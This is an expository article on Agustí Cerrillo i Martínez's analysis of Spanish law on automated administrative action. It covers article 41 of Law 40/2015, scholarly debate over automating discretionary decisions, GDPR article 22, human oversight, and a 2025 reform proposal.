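# Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez on legal guarantees for automated administrative action

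## What Spanish law counts as an automated administrative action

Spanish public administrations let computer systems take some of the steps, and a few of the decisions, that officials used to take. For example, a system can issue a receipt when a citizen files a form online, or turn a speed camera's reading into a traffic report that no officer has handled. Spanish law calls such a step an automated administrative action (*actuación administrativa automatizada*) and regulates it chiefly in article 41 of Law 40/2015, the statute on the legal regime of the public sector. Law 39/2015 governs the common administrative procedure, including how a case opens and ends, what reasons the administration must give, and how a citizen appeals. Royal Decree 203/2021 sets out more detailed rules for applying both laws to electronic administration.

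Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez, who also publishes as Agustí Cerrillo Martínez, is professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya and a member of the Catalan government's Legal Advisory Commission. He led DIGITAPIA, a research project on artificial intelligence in Spanish administrations, with Clara Velasco Rico, who teaches administrative law at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra. In *La regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en España* (2025), Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico describe the project's seven seminars as a meeting ground for academics, officials and companies. Participants in the last seminar worked on a draft reform of the law, which included a new article 41. The new article appeared in Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico's *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada* in April 2025.

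### From tax law to article 41

Administrative law has usually adapted to office technology only after it was already in use. In February 1900, for example, a royal order required every state, provincial and municipal office in Spain to accept typewritten documents on the same terms as handwritten ones. Cerrillo Martínez (2026) recounts this episode in the textbook lesson *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*.

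Automated administrative action first entered Spanish statute in Article 96 of the General Tax Law of 2003, which allowed the tax administration to act automatically if it identified the bodies responsible for programming and supervising the system and the bodies that would decide appeals. According to Cerrillo i Martínez, in *Actividad administrativa automatizada y utilización de algoritmos*, Law 11/2007, on citizens' electronic access to public services, followed that model and extended it beyond tax. Law 39/2015 repealed the 2007 statute with effect from 2 October 2016, according to the official gazette's text, BOE's *Ley 11/2007, de 22 de junio, de acceso electrónico de los ciudadanos* (2007). Article 41 of Law 40/2015 replaced it and, as basic legislation, binds the state, the autonomous communities (Spain's regions) and local councils.

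The wording of the definition has hardly changed since 2007. Cerrillo i Martínez describes the current rule as practically a reproduction of the 2007 one. The April 2024 version of the gazette's consolidated text of Law 40/2015, BOE (2015), shows no amendment to article 41, and the 2026 textbook lesson, which already discusses a Supreme Court judgment of September 2025, quotes the definition in the same words. Neither source would show an amendment made later in 2026.

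### Three conditions

Article 41.1 covers any act or step that a public administration carries out wholly by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and without the direct involvement of a public employee. Cerrillo breaks this into three conditions that must all be met.

Law 40/2015 does not define electronic means, so Cerrillo i Martínez uses the definition in the repealed 2007 law, which covered any equipment or system able to produce, store or transmit documents and data, including telephone networks. Nearly any software qualifies under that definition, including the "robots" of office automation, which are programs that read screens, cross-check databases and fill in forms according to fixed rules. Some administrations use them to process licences for café terraces, and Social Security used one to cut the time needed to register a self-employed worker from minutes to seconds.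 Artificial intelligence also qualifies. Because the law does not limit how autonomous the means may be, Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico conclude that nothing in article 41 prevents an administration from using it. In *Spain*, Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026) reports that this is the general understanding.

The word "wholly" excludes mixed acts, in which a program prepares part of a decision and a clerk completes it. Aragon's 2021 law makes this exclusion explicit. Under that law, automating separate parts of a single act does not count as automated administrative action.

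An automated action must be part of an administrative procedure, but it can occur at any stage, from the opening of a case to the final decision. Cerrillo Martínez's usual examples are routine. When someone files a document online, the electronic registry issues an authenticated copy with the date, time and entry number, as article 16 of Law 39/2015 provides. A system may also check the data in an application against the administration's own records or those of another administration. Speeding reports affect citizens more directly. Fixed, laser or average-speed devices record the offence, and a state centre for automated reports, created by ministerial order in 2007, then processes the case. Cerrillo Martínez counts more than twenty million speeding reports handled by the centre, all from regions that have not taken over traffic powers from the state.

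Public services and general information do not count as automated administrative action, although an administration may automate them. The tax agency runs a chatbot that answers self-employed people's questions about VAT, and Málaga's city council has one that gives bus frequencies and tells jokes. Article 41 does not cover these answers because they are not part of an administrative procedure.

Valero Torrijos (2019), in *Las garantías jurídicas de la inteligencia artificial en la actividad administrativa*, objects to this boundary. He argues that the 2015 legislation still models citizens' guarantees on the formal act and the formal procedure, and that this is plainly too little for the digital transformation society now asks of the public sector. Cerrillo i Martínez quotes the criticism and replies that automation can extend to services as well. That is true, but it does not answer Valero's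 complaint, which concerns protection. Permission to automate an advice line does not carry the duty to name responsible bodies that article 41.2 attaches to formal acts. Royal Decree 203/2021 narrows the gap a little by requiring each electronic office (an administration's official website for legal dealings with citizens) to publish a list of automated actions that includes services.

The word "direct" is decisive in the last condition, because people still specify, program and supervise the system, and the result still belongs to an administrative body headed by a person. An act falls outside the definition only when a person makes the decision after receiving the system's output. Cerrillo Martínez observes that administrations mostly use artificial intelligence in this way, to support the competent official, who then decides on the basis of the algorithm's output. This is decision support,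 not automated administrative action, however heavily the official relies on the output. The national report on Spain in *Controles jurídicos sobre las decisiones algorítmicas de la Administración pública* makes the same distinction between human action with digital assistance and automated action.

It is not always easy to tell whether an action counts as automated. Cerrillo-i-Martínez lists VioGén, a system for preventing gender violence, and RisCanvi, which assesses risk among prisoners, among the older Spanish cases of automated administrative action. But if a police officer or a prison board weighs the score and then decides, the legal definition does not cover the decision.

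The classification matters because the safeguards of article 41 apply only to actions that count as automated. Valero Torrijos points out that, on a literal reading, the prior formalities do not apply to a system if an official must validate its results. He finds this incongruous. The official has to understand a result well enough to answer for it and give reasons, and article 41 does not require any check that the official can. Until Parliament passes specific legislation, he thinks administrations should formally approve their use of an algorithm even when a person makes the decision.

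### A machine without a will

For years, Spanish lawyers doubted that an act with no human author could be an administrative act. In the classical account, an administrative act declares the will of the person who holds the office, and the "theory of the organ" attributes that will to the administration as a legal person. Parada Vázquez concluded from this in 1999 that machines cannot produce legal acts, because such acts are "manifestations of will" and machines have no will.

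In 2009, Martín Delgado conceded that the total absence of a natural person from a decision seems not to fit this construction, but he concluded that automated administrative action is perfectly compatible with the theory of the organ and with the present concept of an administrative act. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico give a practical reason to agree with him, which is that the law can attribute a decision to a body headed by a person even if nobody is present when the decision is made. They also review the case law of Austria's Constitutional Court, which applies the same idea as a test by requiring that an automated decision be clearly attributable to the competent body and traceable to its will.

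Cerrillo says it is now widely accepted that an administrative act can be made without a human being, because legislation has settled the matter. Article 41 provides for acts without an employee's direct involvement. Under article 100.2 of the General Tax Law, an automated reply from the tax administration counts as the formal decision in any procedure that can end that way. Without such a rule, courts can disagree, as they did in 2019 in Italy, where the 1990 procedure statute has no provision for automated procedures. A regional tribunal in Lazio held that software can never wholly replace an official's judgement, while the Council of State accepted the automatic sorting of large numbers of applications, stressing that people had set the rules beforehand.

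It is less clear whether the statute also answers Parada. A body's will is easy to find in a program that applies a rule the body wrote. It is harder to find in a learning system that has drawn its own pattern from past data, and the Italian judges' reassurance about human-made rules applies less well there. The law on public employment also reserves to civil servants any function that involves exercising public powers. Cerrillo-i-Martínez says that this has to be borne in mind but does not explain how it fits with the statute. He thinks the dispute has shifted to discretionary powers, which let the administration choose between several lawful results.

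If no official decides, no official signs, and something else has to tie the document to a public body. Article 43 of Law 40/2015 makes the electronic signature of the official the ordinary rule for electronic acts. For automated ones article 42 offers two substitutes:

- An electronic seal, which rests on a digital certificate issued to the administration or body itself. Under article 40, each administration must publish a list of the seals it uses.
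- A secure verification code, unique to each document, with which the holder can check the document at the electronic office. Any change to the document generates a new document with a different code, so a reader can detect an altered copy.

Either device is used to show which body is responsible for the decision, that the decision reflects the administration's will, and that nobody has tampered with it. The second of these purposes reflects Parada's old objection that no such will could be found in the machine.

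The guarantee is weaker than it appears, because Article 42 provides only that each administration "may determine" when to use these two systems. Cerrillo i Martínez infers that an administration can choose between them and can decide that some automated actions need neither. Omitting both would hardly matter for an exchange of data between two offices, but a citizen who received a fine with neither would have little proof of where it came from.

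### What the text leaves undecided

Spanish administrations have used article 41 mainly for simple, routine tasks with little legal weight. By "simple", Cerrillo means that the task only involves checking data or passing it on, and requires no complex interpretation of the law, reasoning or analysis of the facts. The legal definition of an automated action depends on little more than whether a person took part. This works well enough for registry receipts, but the same definition also covers a learning system that grants or refuses a benefit.

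The core of Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico's diagnosis is that neither Article 41 nor Law 39/2015 limits the steps or powers an administration may automate, or gives criteria for deciding whether to do so. Article 41 does not exclude artificial intelligence either. Alamillo and Urios had already observed in 2011 that choosing which acts to automate is a discretionary decision of the competent body. Some special laws are more specific. The Social Security statute, for instance, authorises automated decisions on unemployment and other benefits but excludes non-contributory pensions, and several autonomous communities have set their own limits.

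It is hard to tell how urgent the gap is, because Spain keeps no register of automated administrative actions. The only systematic study that Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico could point to was a 2020 study by the Catalan data protection authority, which covered only Catalonia. Their impression in 2025 was that the automated systems administrations did use usually followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The reform addresses future risks more than damage already done.

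Paragraph 1 of the 2025 proposal keeps the existing definition but adds that the electronic means are "based on rules and/or on artificial intelligence systems". On Cerrillo's reading, present law already covers artificial intelligence, so the added phrase does not extend the definition. It does rule out the contrary reading, in line with the proposal's declared aim of legal certainty. The "and/or" also makes it unnecessary to decide whether a given program counts as artificial intelligence. The AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to generate an output, and lawyers could argue at length over whether a program infers or merely calculates. Under the proposed paragraph, the safeguards in the rest of the article would apply either way.

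The change would leave the other two conditions as they are. Chatbots and other automated services would remain outside article 41, so it does not resolve Valero's objection. Systems that only advise an official would also remain outside the article, although Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico themselves conclude, after reviewing the Austrian debate, that assisted decisions cause the greatest problems.

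## Which decisions may be automated, and how people must oversee them

Article 41 does not specify which powers an administration may automate, so Spanish scholars debate where the limit should lie. They disagree about discretionary powers but largely agree that rule-bound powers, where the law fixes the result once the conditions are met, may be automated. A program that checks those conditions reaches the same answer an official would have to reach. Huergo Lora (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones Públicas*, thinks it almost obligatory to use software for such decisions, so that staff can oversee the system and help citizens understand its results.

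### The dispute over discretion

Cerrillo i Martínez traces the restrictive view back to 2007, when Valero Torrijos accepted automation for rule-bound decisions but rejected it for discretionary ones. In 2019 Juli Ponce Solé, professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, gave this view its best-known name when he called for a "reservation of humanity", under which the law would keep certain decisions for human beings. He also recommended banning the use of AI to exercise discretionary powers. In later work he accepts AI as support for the official who decides.

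Spanish lawyers have traditionally treated discretion as a free choice between options that are equally acceptable in law. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, Ponce Solé (2024) argues instead that the right to good administration obliges officials to weigh every relevant factor with due care, ignore irrelevant ones and consider the circumstances of the particular case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises this right, and the Spanish Supreme Court finds it implicit in the Constitution.

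A rule-based program cannot do this, because someone has to fix its answers in advance. English lawyers call the problem "fettering" and hold that anyone with a discretionary power must not "shut his ears" to an application. Ponce finds a Spanish counterpart in a Supreme Court judgment of October 2015. A statute had given the administration discretion in reviewing the prices of certain medicines, but a royal decree turned the review into an automatic calculation with a single parameter. The Court annulled that part of the decree.

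Learning systems have no fixed formula, so Ponce needs other arguments against them. Ponce Solé (2025), in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos*, offers four:

- Machines lack empathy, which he considers necessary for good discretionary decisions.
- They cannot perform abduction, the kind of inference that forms a new hypothesis to explain an observation.
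- Citizens have a right to a hearing, and a human being must consider and answer what they say.
- The administration must give reasons, and an opaque system cannot supply them.

Courts have given the last argument some support. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that the administration cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers' data, because the relevant directive required predetermined criteria.

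Other authors would allow more automation. In 2009 Martín Delgado accepted it for decisions involving low-intensity discretion, such as "technical discretion", where the choice depends on expert criteria. Ponce rejects this exception. In his view, a technical standard still leaves a choice, because experts often reach different answers that are all defensible.

Cerrillo also cites permissive views from Andrés Boix Palop and Huergo Lora. Boix wrote in 2020 that discretionary decisions may be where AI improves quality most. Huergo wrote that year only that an administration exercising discretion may validly use algorithmic predictions "among other factors", and his 2024 article calls the use of AI for final decisions highly questionable.

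Huergo accepts AI mainly for two purposes. If the law refers to a probability, such as a "risk", a predictive model can help establish it. AI can also guide preparatory steps, such as choosing whom to inspect, because the worst result of a mistake is an inspection that finds nothing. But a final decision usually depends on proven facts, and a model supplies only probabilities.

The decision also depends on a preference. During the COVID pandemic, one Spanish region restricted bars and restaurants while another left them open. A model could have estimated the infections and the economic losses, but somebody had to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other. Huergo thinks a person must make that choice, for structural as well as legal reasons.

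Cerrillo is closer to Ponce on final decisions than the usual grouping suggests, though he does not rely on empathy. He describes the human intellect as a black box, much harder to decipher than any AI system, and notes that officials may make a decision for political or career reasons and later justify it in legal terms.

### Cerrillo's quality test

Cerrillo does not think a single general answer is possible. In his view, an administration may automate a discretionary decision if the system can decide as well as a person or better. He developed the argument in a 2020 article on whether algorithmic decisions by public administrations are reliable, and his later chapter restates it. The precautionary principle governs the whole exercise, so the administration should also analyse the risks to other principles and interests before it goes ahead. He asks it to consider:

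- the type of decision, since analysis suits a machine better than judgement or the weighing of competing interests
- the setting, and in particular how complex and uncertain it is
- the data, which must be sufficient in quantity and quality
- any personal capacities the decision requires, such as empathy or common sense.

The administration then compares these needs with what the technology can do at the time. Two invented cases show how this works.

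In the first, a resident asks her town council for a certificate that she appears on the municipal register. The council has no choice to make. The setting is simple, the register holds all the data, and copying an entry takes no empathy. The system passes easily, provided the register is correct. In a similar real case, a 2023 instruction from Barcelona's port authority lets a system certify that a user has no unpaid debts to the port.

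In the second invented case, a regional government pays grants to people who look after a relative at home. The rules require it to weigh the relative's needs, the carer's own health and the help the rest of the family can give. One applicant has a sister living nearby, which would normally count against her, but the two have not spoken for years. Whoever decides must weigh these circumstances without knowing how the household will cope next year. The medical reports vary in quality, and the most important fact may come out only in conversation. Under Cerrillo's criteria, an official should make the decision, using a file prepared by the system.

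The region could still automate part of the scheme, such as refusing applicants who live elsewhere. In 2020 Galicia declared that decisions to grant or refuse certain employment aid would be automated when the system could check the requirements automatically.

### The evidence behind the test

The answer on the care grant depends on claims about what AI does badly, and those claims are now dated. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico wrote in 2025 that AI could not yet match people in complex or very uncertain settings, or in tasks such as interpreting a rule or weighing rights against each other. Their sources for these claims were published between 2015 and 2023. They cite an article on AI and bureaucratic discretion, a survey of how clients perceive automated decisions and a literature review on the adoption of AI for the claim about complexity. For legal interpretation, they cite a 2015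 article about "robo notices", the copyright complaints that software sends out in bulk. None of these works tested a current language model on an administrative file.

Models in late 2026 reason far better than those available when those works appeared, so we can no longer safely assume that an official will interpret a statute better than a model. Cerrillo allowed for this by saying that his conclusion was neither absolute nor permanent and would need updating.

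Cerrillo Martínez has since partly revised his view. His earlier chapter gave machines a smaller role in complex settings, but his 2026 textbook says that AI can already carry out complex analysis in a fraction of the time and that it outperforms people where data are plentiful. The textbook still warns about very uncertain settings and poor data, where it says AI makes far more errors than public employees, though it cites no study for that comparison.

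Under the test today, complexity alone no longer rules out automating the care grant. The remaining obstacles are how little the file contains and the household's uncertain future. The region could partly overcome the first by collecting better information. But general progress does not show that a particular system handles care applications well. The region would have to try the system on real files alongside officials and examine unusual cases as well as average ones, because a single fault can recur across thousands of decisions.

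Neither Cerrillo's chapter nor his textbook describes a trial of this kind. Without an outside examiner, the administration that wants the system would also be the one evaluating it. Cerrillo does propose a public body to oversee how administrations design and use algorithms, and that body could serve as the examiner.

The results of such a trial would be hard to measure. In a rule-bound case, an examiner can compare the output with the correct result, but a discretionary power allows several lawful results. If the trial measures agreement with past decisions, a system can score well by repeating officials' old habits, and Cerrillo and Velasco Rico themselves warn that systems trained on past data may fossilise the criteria for deciding. If it measures something else, such as consistency or the welfare of carers, somebody must first choose that goal, which is a value choice that Huergo says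 a machine cannot make.

Cerrillo's test of quality also answers only part of Ponce's objection. Ponce's points about empathy and abduction concern what machines can do, and he limits his conclusion to "the present state of the art". Better machines could overturn it, and the claim about abduction looks weak now that AI systems form and test hypotheses in research. But if the right to a hearing entitles the applicant to have a person listen to her account of her sister, even an excellent decision by a machine does not satisfy it. Cerrillo might reply that hearings exist to improve decisions, so a good enough system could make up for the lack of one. He does not make that argument, and without it his test does not answer this part of Ponce's objection.

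### Limits in the regions and in Germany

Cerrillo reports in the chapter and the textbook that several autonomous communities have set their own limits. Germany's federal law on administrative procedure, amended in 2017, offers a contrast.

| Law | Limit on automation |
|---|---|
| Catalonia, Law 26/2010, article 44 | Only acts that a program can adopt on objective criteria and parameters |
| Andalusia, Decree 622/2019, article 40 | No activities that involve value judgements |
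| Aragon, Law 5/2021, article 43 | An action that needs subjective criteria does not count as automated |
| Balearic Islands, Law 7/2024, article 66 | No activities that involve value judgements, "in any case" |
| Galicia, Law 2/2025, article 12 | AI may adopt formal acts, in principle, only if they need no subjective assessment or legal interpretation |
| Castilla-La Mancha, Law 4/2025 | A person must validate AI decisions, unless they need no subjective assessment or legal interpretation |
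| Germany, section 35a | Full automation only if a legal provision allows it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation |

Cerrillo reads the older Spanish rules as written mainly for rule-bound powers, but he thinks they leave room to automate some discretionary decisions. The Catalan test of "objective criteria and parameters" could be met, for example, if an administration turned its discretion into a points scale and programmed the scale. Cerrillo and Velasco Rico, writing before the Galician law passed, described the bill as allowing automated discretionary decisions in exceptional cases, if the design of the system had already left the administration no choice to make. Ponce would regard settling the choice in advance like this as fettering discretion.

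Cerrillo's reading of the Aragonese law is less convincing. He concludes that it could allow discretionary decisions to be automated, because it calls for later rules on modelling algorithms and publishing decision trees and source code. But a program that only applies fixed rules also has source code and may use a decision tree, so these provisions don't show that the law extends to discretion.

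The two laws of 2025 are stricter in that they restrict AI wherever a decision needs legal interpretation, and even a rule-bound power may need that if the wording of a condition is unclear. Castilla-La Mancha, unlike the others, lets AI produce the decision as long as a person validates it.

The German rule requires a specific legal basis for each kind of automated act and excludes discretionary decisions wherever it applies. In Spain, article 41 generally permits automated acts, and the regional limits do not bind the state administration. The closest national equivalent is the Charter of Digital Rights, which the government approved in 2021 but which is not binding law. It would reserve discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides for automated ones with adequate guarantees.

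### Article 22 of the GDPR and the 2025 proposal

Throughout Spain, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. An administration exercising public powers will usually have to rely on the last exception, and the law that authorises the decision must also lay down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

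A further restriction would apply to the care grant because the file contains health data. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

An administration cannot avoid these rules by having an official sign whatever the system produces. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be real, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

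Paragraph 3 of the 2025 proposal is meant to supply the missing authorisation. It would allow automated processing of personal data that has legal or similarly significant effects in any automated administrative action, provided the administration guarantees the rights recognised in data protection law. The permission is clear and would have the rank of a statute.

The safeguards are weaker because the GDPR leaves them to the authorising law, and paragraph 3 refers back to data protection law. That reference brings in rights to information, access and rectification. But the GDPR's minimum safeguards, which include human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision, formally apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. Ponce relies on these safeguards when he argues that a human must answer the citizen. He has some support in the GDPR's preamble, under which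 suitable safeguards should include human intervention in any case.

Royal Decree 203/2021 partly fills the gap. Its article 13 requires the resolution authorising an automated action to establish suitable safeguards, but it binds only the state administration. Paragraph 3 would meet the GDPR's requirement more securely if it listed the three rights itself.

The paragraph and the rest of the proposed article also do not distinguish between rule-bound and discretionary decisions. The law Cerrillo helped to draft therefore does not include his quality test.

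### What human oversight can do

Cerrillo thinks every automated decision should have some form of human oversight. Before the system starts, people can approve its technical specifications and assess its likely effect on citizens' rights. They can limit the system to drafting proposals, which an official then accepts or rejects. Or they can monitor the results as they come out, with varying degrees of power to stop them.

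Each method catches different mistakes. In the care grant, someone who checks the specifications may notice that the program counts the wrong kind of income, but will not learn about the estranged sister. An official who reads the draft decision may find out about her, if they have time to read the whole file. Monitoring can reveal that grants in one district have suddenly fallen, which is hard to see from individual files.

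Spanish law requires little human supervision of automated decisions. Article 41.2 obliges the administration to name the bodies responsible for supervision, but it does not specify how closely they must supervise or require a person to check each result. In a report completed in October 2024, Cerrillo-i-Martínez wrote that Spanish legislation did not yet require the kind of human supervision that scholars were debating. Castilla-La Mancha introduced its validation rule in 2025.

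Cerrillo's textbook adds that oversight depends on each administrative body's knowledge, capacities and resources. It presents the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence as a response where these are lacking. The agency may help with technical questions, but it cannot review care applications for every town council.

Even well-resourced overseers may fail. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies assign to them. The policies can make a faulty system look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to show evidence that its proposed oversight works and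 to obtain public approval.

Ponce attributes the problem partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output and rarely question it. His extreme example is drivers who have died in the desert after following their satellite navigation. He also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of American missiles. People can overrule machines, but it would be unwise to design a benefits office on the assumption that all its staff will do so when needed.

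This evidence weakens the solution that Cerrillo's criteria suggest for the care grant. If the official accepts nearly every draft, the system is in effect making the decisions, yet article 41's safeguards do not apply to them. Cerrillo and Velasco Rico cite Green's article only on the limits of AI in changing circumstances and do not discuss his findings about overseers.

The AI Act addresses the problem more directly, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the care-grant system would probably qualify, but a simple program that issues certificates under rules written by people would not. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard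 or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under article 26, the administration using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

The Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but it has no general rule reserving discretionary decisions for humans (a "reservation of humanity"). For most high-risk systems, it also does not require a person to confirm each result. A regional government could formally comply by appointing a trained official with the power to overrule the care-grant system, even if the official never did so.

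## Approval, responsibility and audit before a system is used

Before a Spanish administration starts an automated system, it must comply with article 41.2 of Law 40/2015, which is printed in the finance ministry's collection of laws on electronic administration (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2021). Article 41.2 has only two sentences, both about deciding which bodies are responsible.

### The bodies an administration must name

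The administration must establish in advance which body or bodies are competent for:

- defining the specifications, meaning what the program has to do
- programming it
- maintaining it
- supervising it and controlling its quality
- "where appropriate" (*en su caso*), auditing the information system and its source code.

The administration must also name the body responsible for the action if somebody challenges it. One body may take on several of these tasks. The article does not require anyone to test the program or justify the choice to automate, and it does not specify what happens to a decision if the administration never named the bodies.

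The Social Security Treasury (Tesorería General de la Seguridad Social), which registers workers and collects contributions, went through this process in June 2024. Its *Resolución de 27 de junio de 2024* (2024) automates a single type of decision. Employers and their agents file requests through the online RED system. If the Treasury asks for a missing document and does not receive it within ten days, it now automatically issues a decision treating the request as withdrawn.

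The Treasury put its department for registration and contributions in charge of the specifications, and Social Security's IT department in charge of everything else, from programming to audit. Each decision is legally attributed to the director of a local Social Security office, and the applicant has one month to appeal to the provincial directorate. The local director may never have seen the case, but the decision must be attributed to an official because this kind of appeal goes to the superior of whoever made the decision.

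The division of work is less reassuring, because the same department writes, checks and audits the program. Article 41.2 allows this because it does not require the auditor to be independent. Cerrillo-i-Martínez also reads the words "where appropriate" as letting the administration decide whether to have an audit at all.

Naming an auditor may also achieve little if the administration bought the software. Cerrillo i Martínez notes that an administration may lack information about an algorithm because an outside company created it. A public body's contract may give it no right to see the source code, even if it has formal authority to audit that code.

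### An approval duty that lapsed and partly returned

Article 45.4 of Spain's Law 30/1992 required the competent body to approve any program that an administration was going to use to exercise its powers, and to make the program's features public. According to Cerrillo i Martínez, administrations repeatedly ignored this duty, so Law 11/2007 dropped it.

Widespread disobedience was an odd reason to repeal the 1992 duty, and later rules have not fully replaced it. As worded, the duty covered every program used to exercise public powers, including programs that only advised an official, which Article 41.2 does not cover.

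Royal Decree 203/2021 reintroduced formal approval for some administrations. Under article 13.2, the head of the competent body must authorise each automated action in a resolution and publish that resolution at the electronic office. The resolution must state which appeals are available, where to lodge them and by when, and must establish suitable measures to safeguard people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

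This paragraph binds only the state administration because only paragraphs 1 and 3 of article 13 are basic legislation, according to a commentary from the legal publisher Aranzadi La Ley. Paragraph 1 merely refers back to article 41, and paragraph 3 refers local councils to the rules on nationally accredited local officials. The Supreme Court partly upheld a challenge by Catalonia to the decree in its *Sentencia de 30 de mayo de 2022*, but state bodies have continued to cite article 13.

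The Treasury's 2024 resolution, for example, meets the requirements on appeals and publication, but its preamble omits the duty to establish safeguards when it paraphrases article 13.2, and the only safeguard in its provisions is the appeal. The system poses a risk even though its task is simple, because a failed upload could be enough to end somebody's request.

Some regions have their own approval rules. Catalonia's 2020 decree on digital administration requires a resolution before an automated action starts, and the Catalan government publishes these resolutions at its electronic office. Galicia's 2019 law requires the full text to be published in the region's electronic office and official gazette.

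Article 11.1.i of Royal Decree 203/2021 applies more widely. Every electronic office must publish a list of actions, and for each one the administration must describe how the system is designed and how it works, the arrangements for accountability and transparency, and the data used to configure and train the system. This comes close to the public disclosure that the 1992 law required, but it does not involve prior approval, and it has not produced a national register either.

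### How a port and two cities apply the rules

The port of Barcelona has gone well beyond the minimum. Autoridad Portuaria de Barcelona's *Resolución de 24 de julio de 2023* (2023) contains a general instruction, which does not itself put any system into use. For each procedure it wants to automate, the port must follow these steps:

1. The department that sets the specifications and the one that builds the software jointly sign a feasibility analysis.
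2. The designers define the platform, the electronic signature and the method for auditing the code. If the system will make a decision, they also set out the objective criteria, how the port will update them, and how users can check whether they meet them.
3. The body with power to decide the procedure approves the automation in a separate resolution, which names the departments responsible and the body that answers for challenges. For simple certificates, the director general gives the approval.
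4. The port adds the procedure and its rules to a public list at its electronic office.
5. At least every two years, somebody audits the system to check that it works correctly and that its technology is up to date.

Every document the system produces must also carry a footer stating that it is automated.

The instruction covers all the bodies listed in article 41.2 and makes the optional audit a regular one. It follows the royal decree less fully, because the minimum contents in article 3 of the instruction do not include appeal deadlines or safeguards for citizens' rights, although the preamble mentions both duties. The instruction also does not require a description of training data, but this matters little while the port limits automated decisions to published, objective criteria.

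The port's audit has the same weakness as the Treasury's, because by default the people who maintain the application carry it out. The port can appoint someone else, though, and its template lists the internal audit department as one option.

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico find very little of interest for automated decisions and AI in the rules that the city councils of Madrid and Barcelona adopted in 2021 and 2022, because the rules practically reproduce the statute and add nothing relevant. This criticism is fair for Barcelona's decree, which mostly repeats the list of responsible bodies. It is a little harsh on Madrid, which requires the bodies that define what the system does, supervise it and answer for challenges to be senior ones with responsibility for the subject matter. A city following that rule could not leave all supervision to its IT department, as the Treasury did.

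Barcelona has a separate internal protocol for AI. Cerrillo-i-Martínez explains that it requires an impact assessment by an advisory council for high-risk systems, along with an entry in a municipal register.

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico prefer a model by-law from Localret, a consortium whose templates many Catalan councils use. Under this model, the mayor decides by decree which actions to automate. Before the council adopts an AI system, its digital transformation office must write a reasoned report on matters such as the system's reliability, its environmental impact, its effect on citizens' rights, and whether the council can explain its decisions. A small council could struggle to produce such a report, but someone would at least have to consider whether adopting the system was a good idea.

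### Whether an algorithm is a regulation

All these rules let an administration approve a program through an ordinary administrative decision. Andrés Boix Palop argued in 2020 that this is not enough, because algorithms function as regulations. Cerrillo Martínez summarises his position as requiring administrations to adopt algorithms through the procedure for making regulations, publish them like other legal rules, and accept the same forms of review. In Spain that procedure normally includes a public consultation and a hearing for those affected. A court can also annul a regulation for everyone, so one successful case could remove a faulty rule.

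Huergo Lora rejected the comparison the same year, writing that "algorithms are algorithms and regulations are regulations". In his view, an algorithm may be an auxiliary tool, a complement to legal rules or a means of making decisions more objective. Cerrillo Martínez thinks there is probably no single answer, because algorithms differ in their design, purpose and capacity to innovate.

Innovation is the most useful of these criteria, since Spanish lawyers already use it to distinguish a regulation, which adds something new to the legal order, from an individual act, which applies existing law. In the invented care-grant scheme, if the published rules award two points for each daily hour of care and the program adds them up, the program creates nothing new. But suppose the rules only require the region to consider what help the family can give, and the programmers decide to deduct five points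 if the applicant has a sister living within ten kilometres. They have then made a rule that nobody outside the project has seen and that will apply to every applicant.

Boix's argument is weak in the first case and strong in the second. Cerrillo's position fits both, but in his textbook he does not explain how to tell the two cases apart or who should decide. If an administration classified its own programs, it would have a reason to call them all mere tools.

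Learning systems are harder to fit into Boix's scheme because their internal weights can change whenever someone retrains them, and a public consultation each time would be unworkable. The region could instead set the system's goal and the factors it may consider by regulation, and leave the weights to technical approval. The port already does something similar on a small scale. It must formally approve and publish its criteria, and only the body that approved them can change them, but its instruction gives the public no chance to comment before the criteria are approved.

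### What paragraph 2 of the 2025 proposal would change

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico propose requiring a reasoned assessment before any automated action begins, rather than treating algorithms as regulations. The requirement is in paragraph 2 of their April 2025 draft, which the table compares with the present article.

| Duty | Article 41.2 today | April 2025 draft, paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
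| Name the bodies for specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control | Yes | No |
| Name the body that answers for challenges | Yes | No |
| Name a body for audit | Where appropriate | No |
| Assess the degree of automation, the legal effects, and the impact on rights and on the law's general principles | No | Yes, with reasons |
| Check the system against the national security and interoperability schemes | No | Yes |
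| Set minimum contents for the specifications | No | Yes: design, operation, transparency, supervision, control and accountability |
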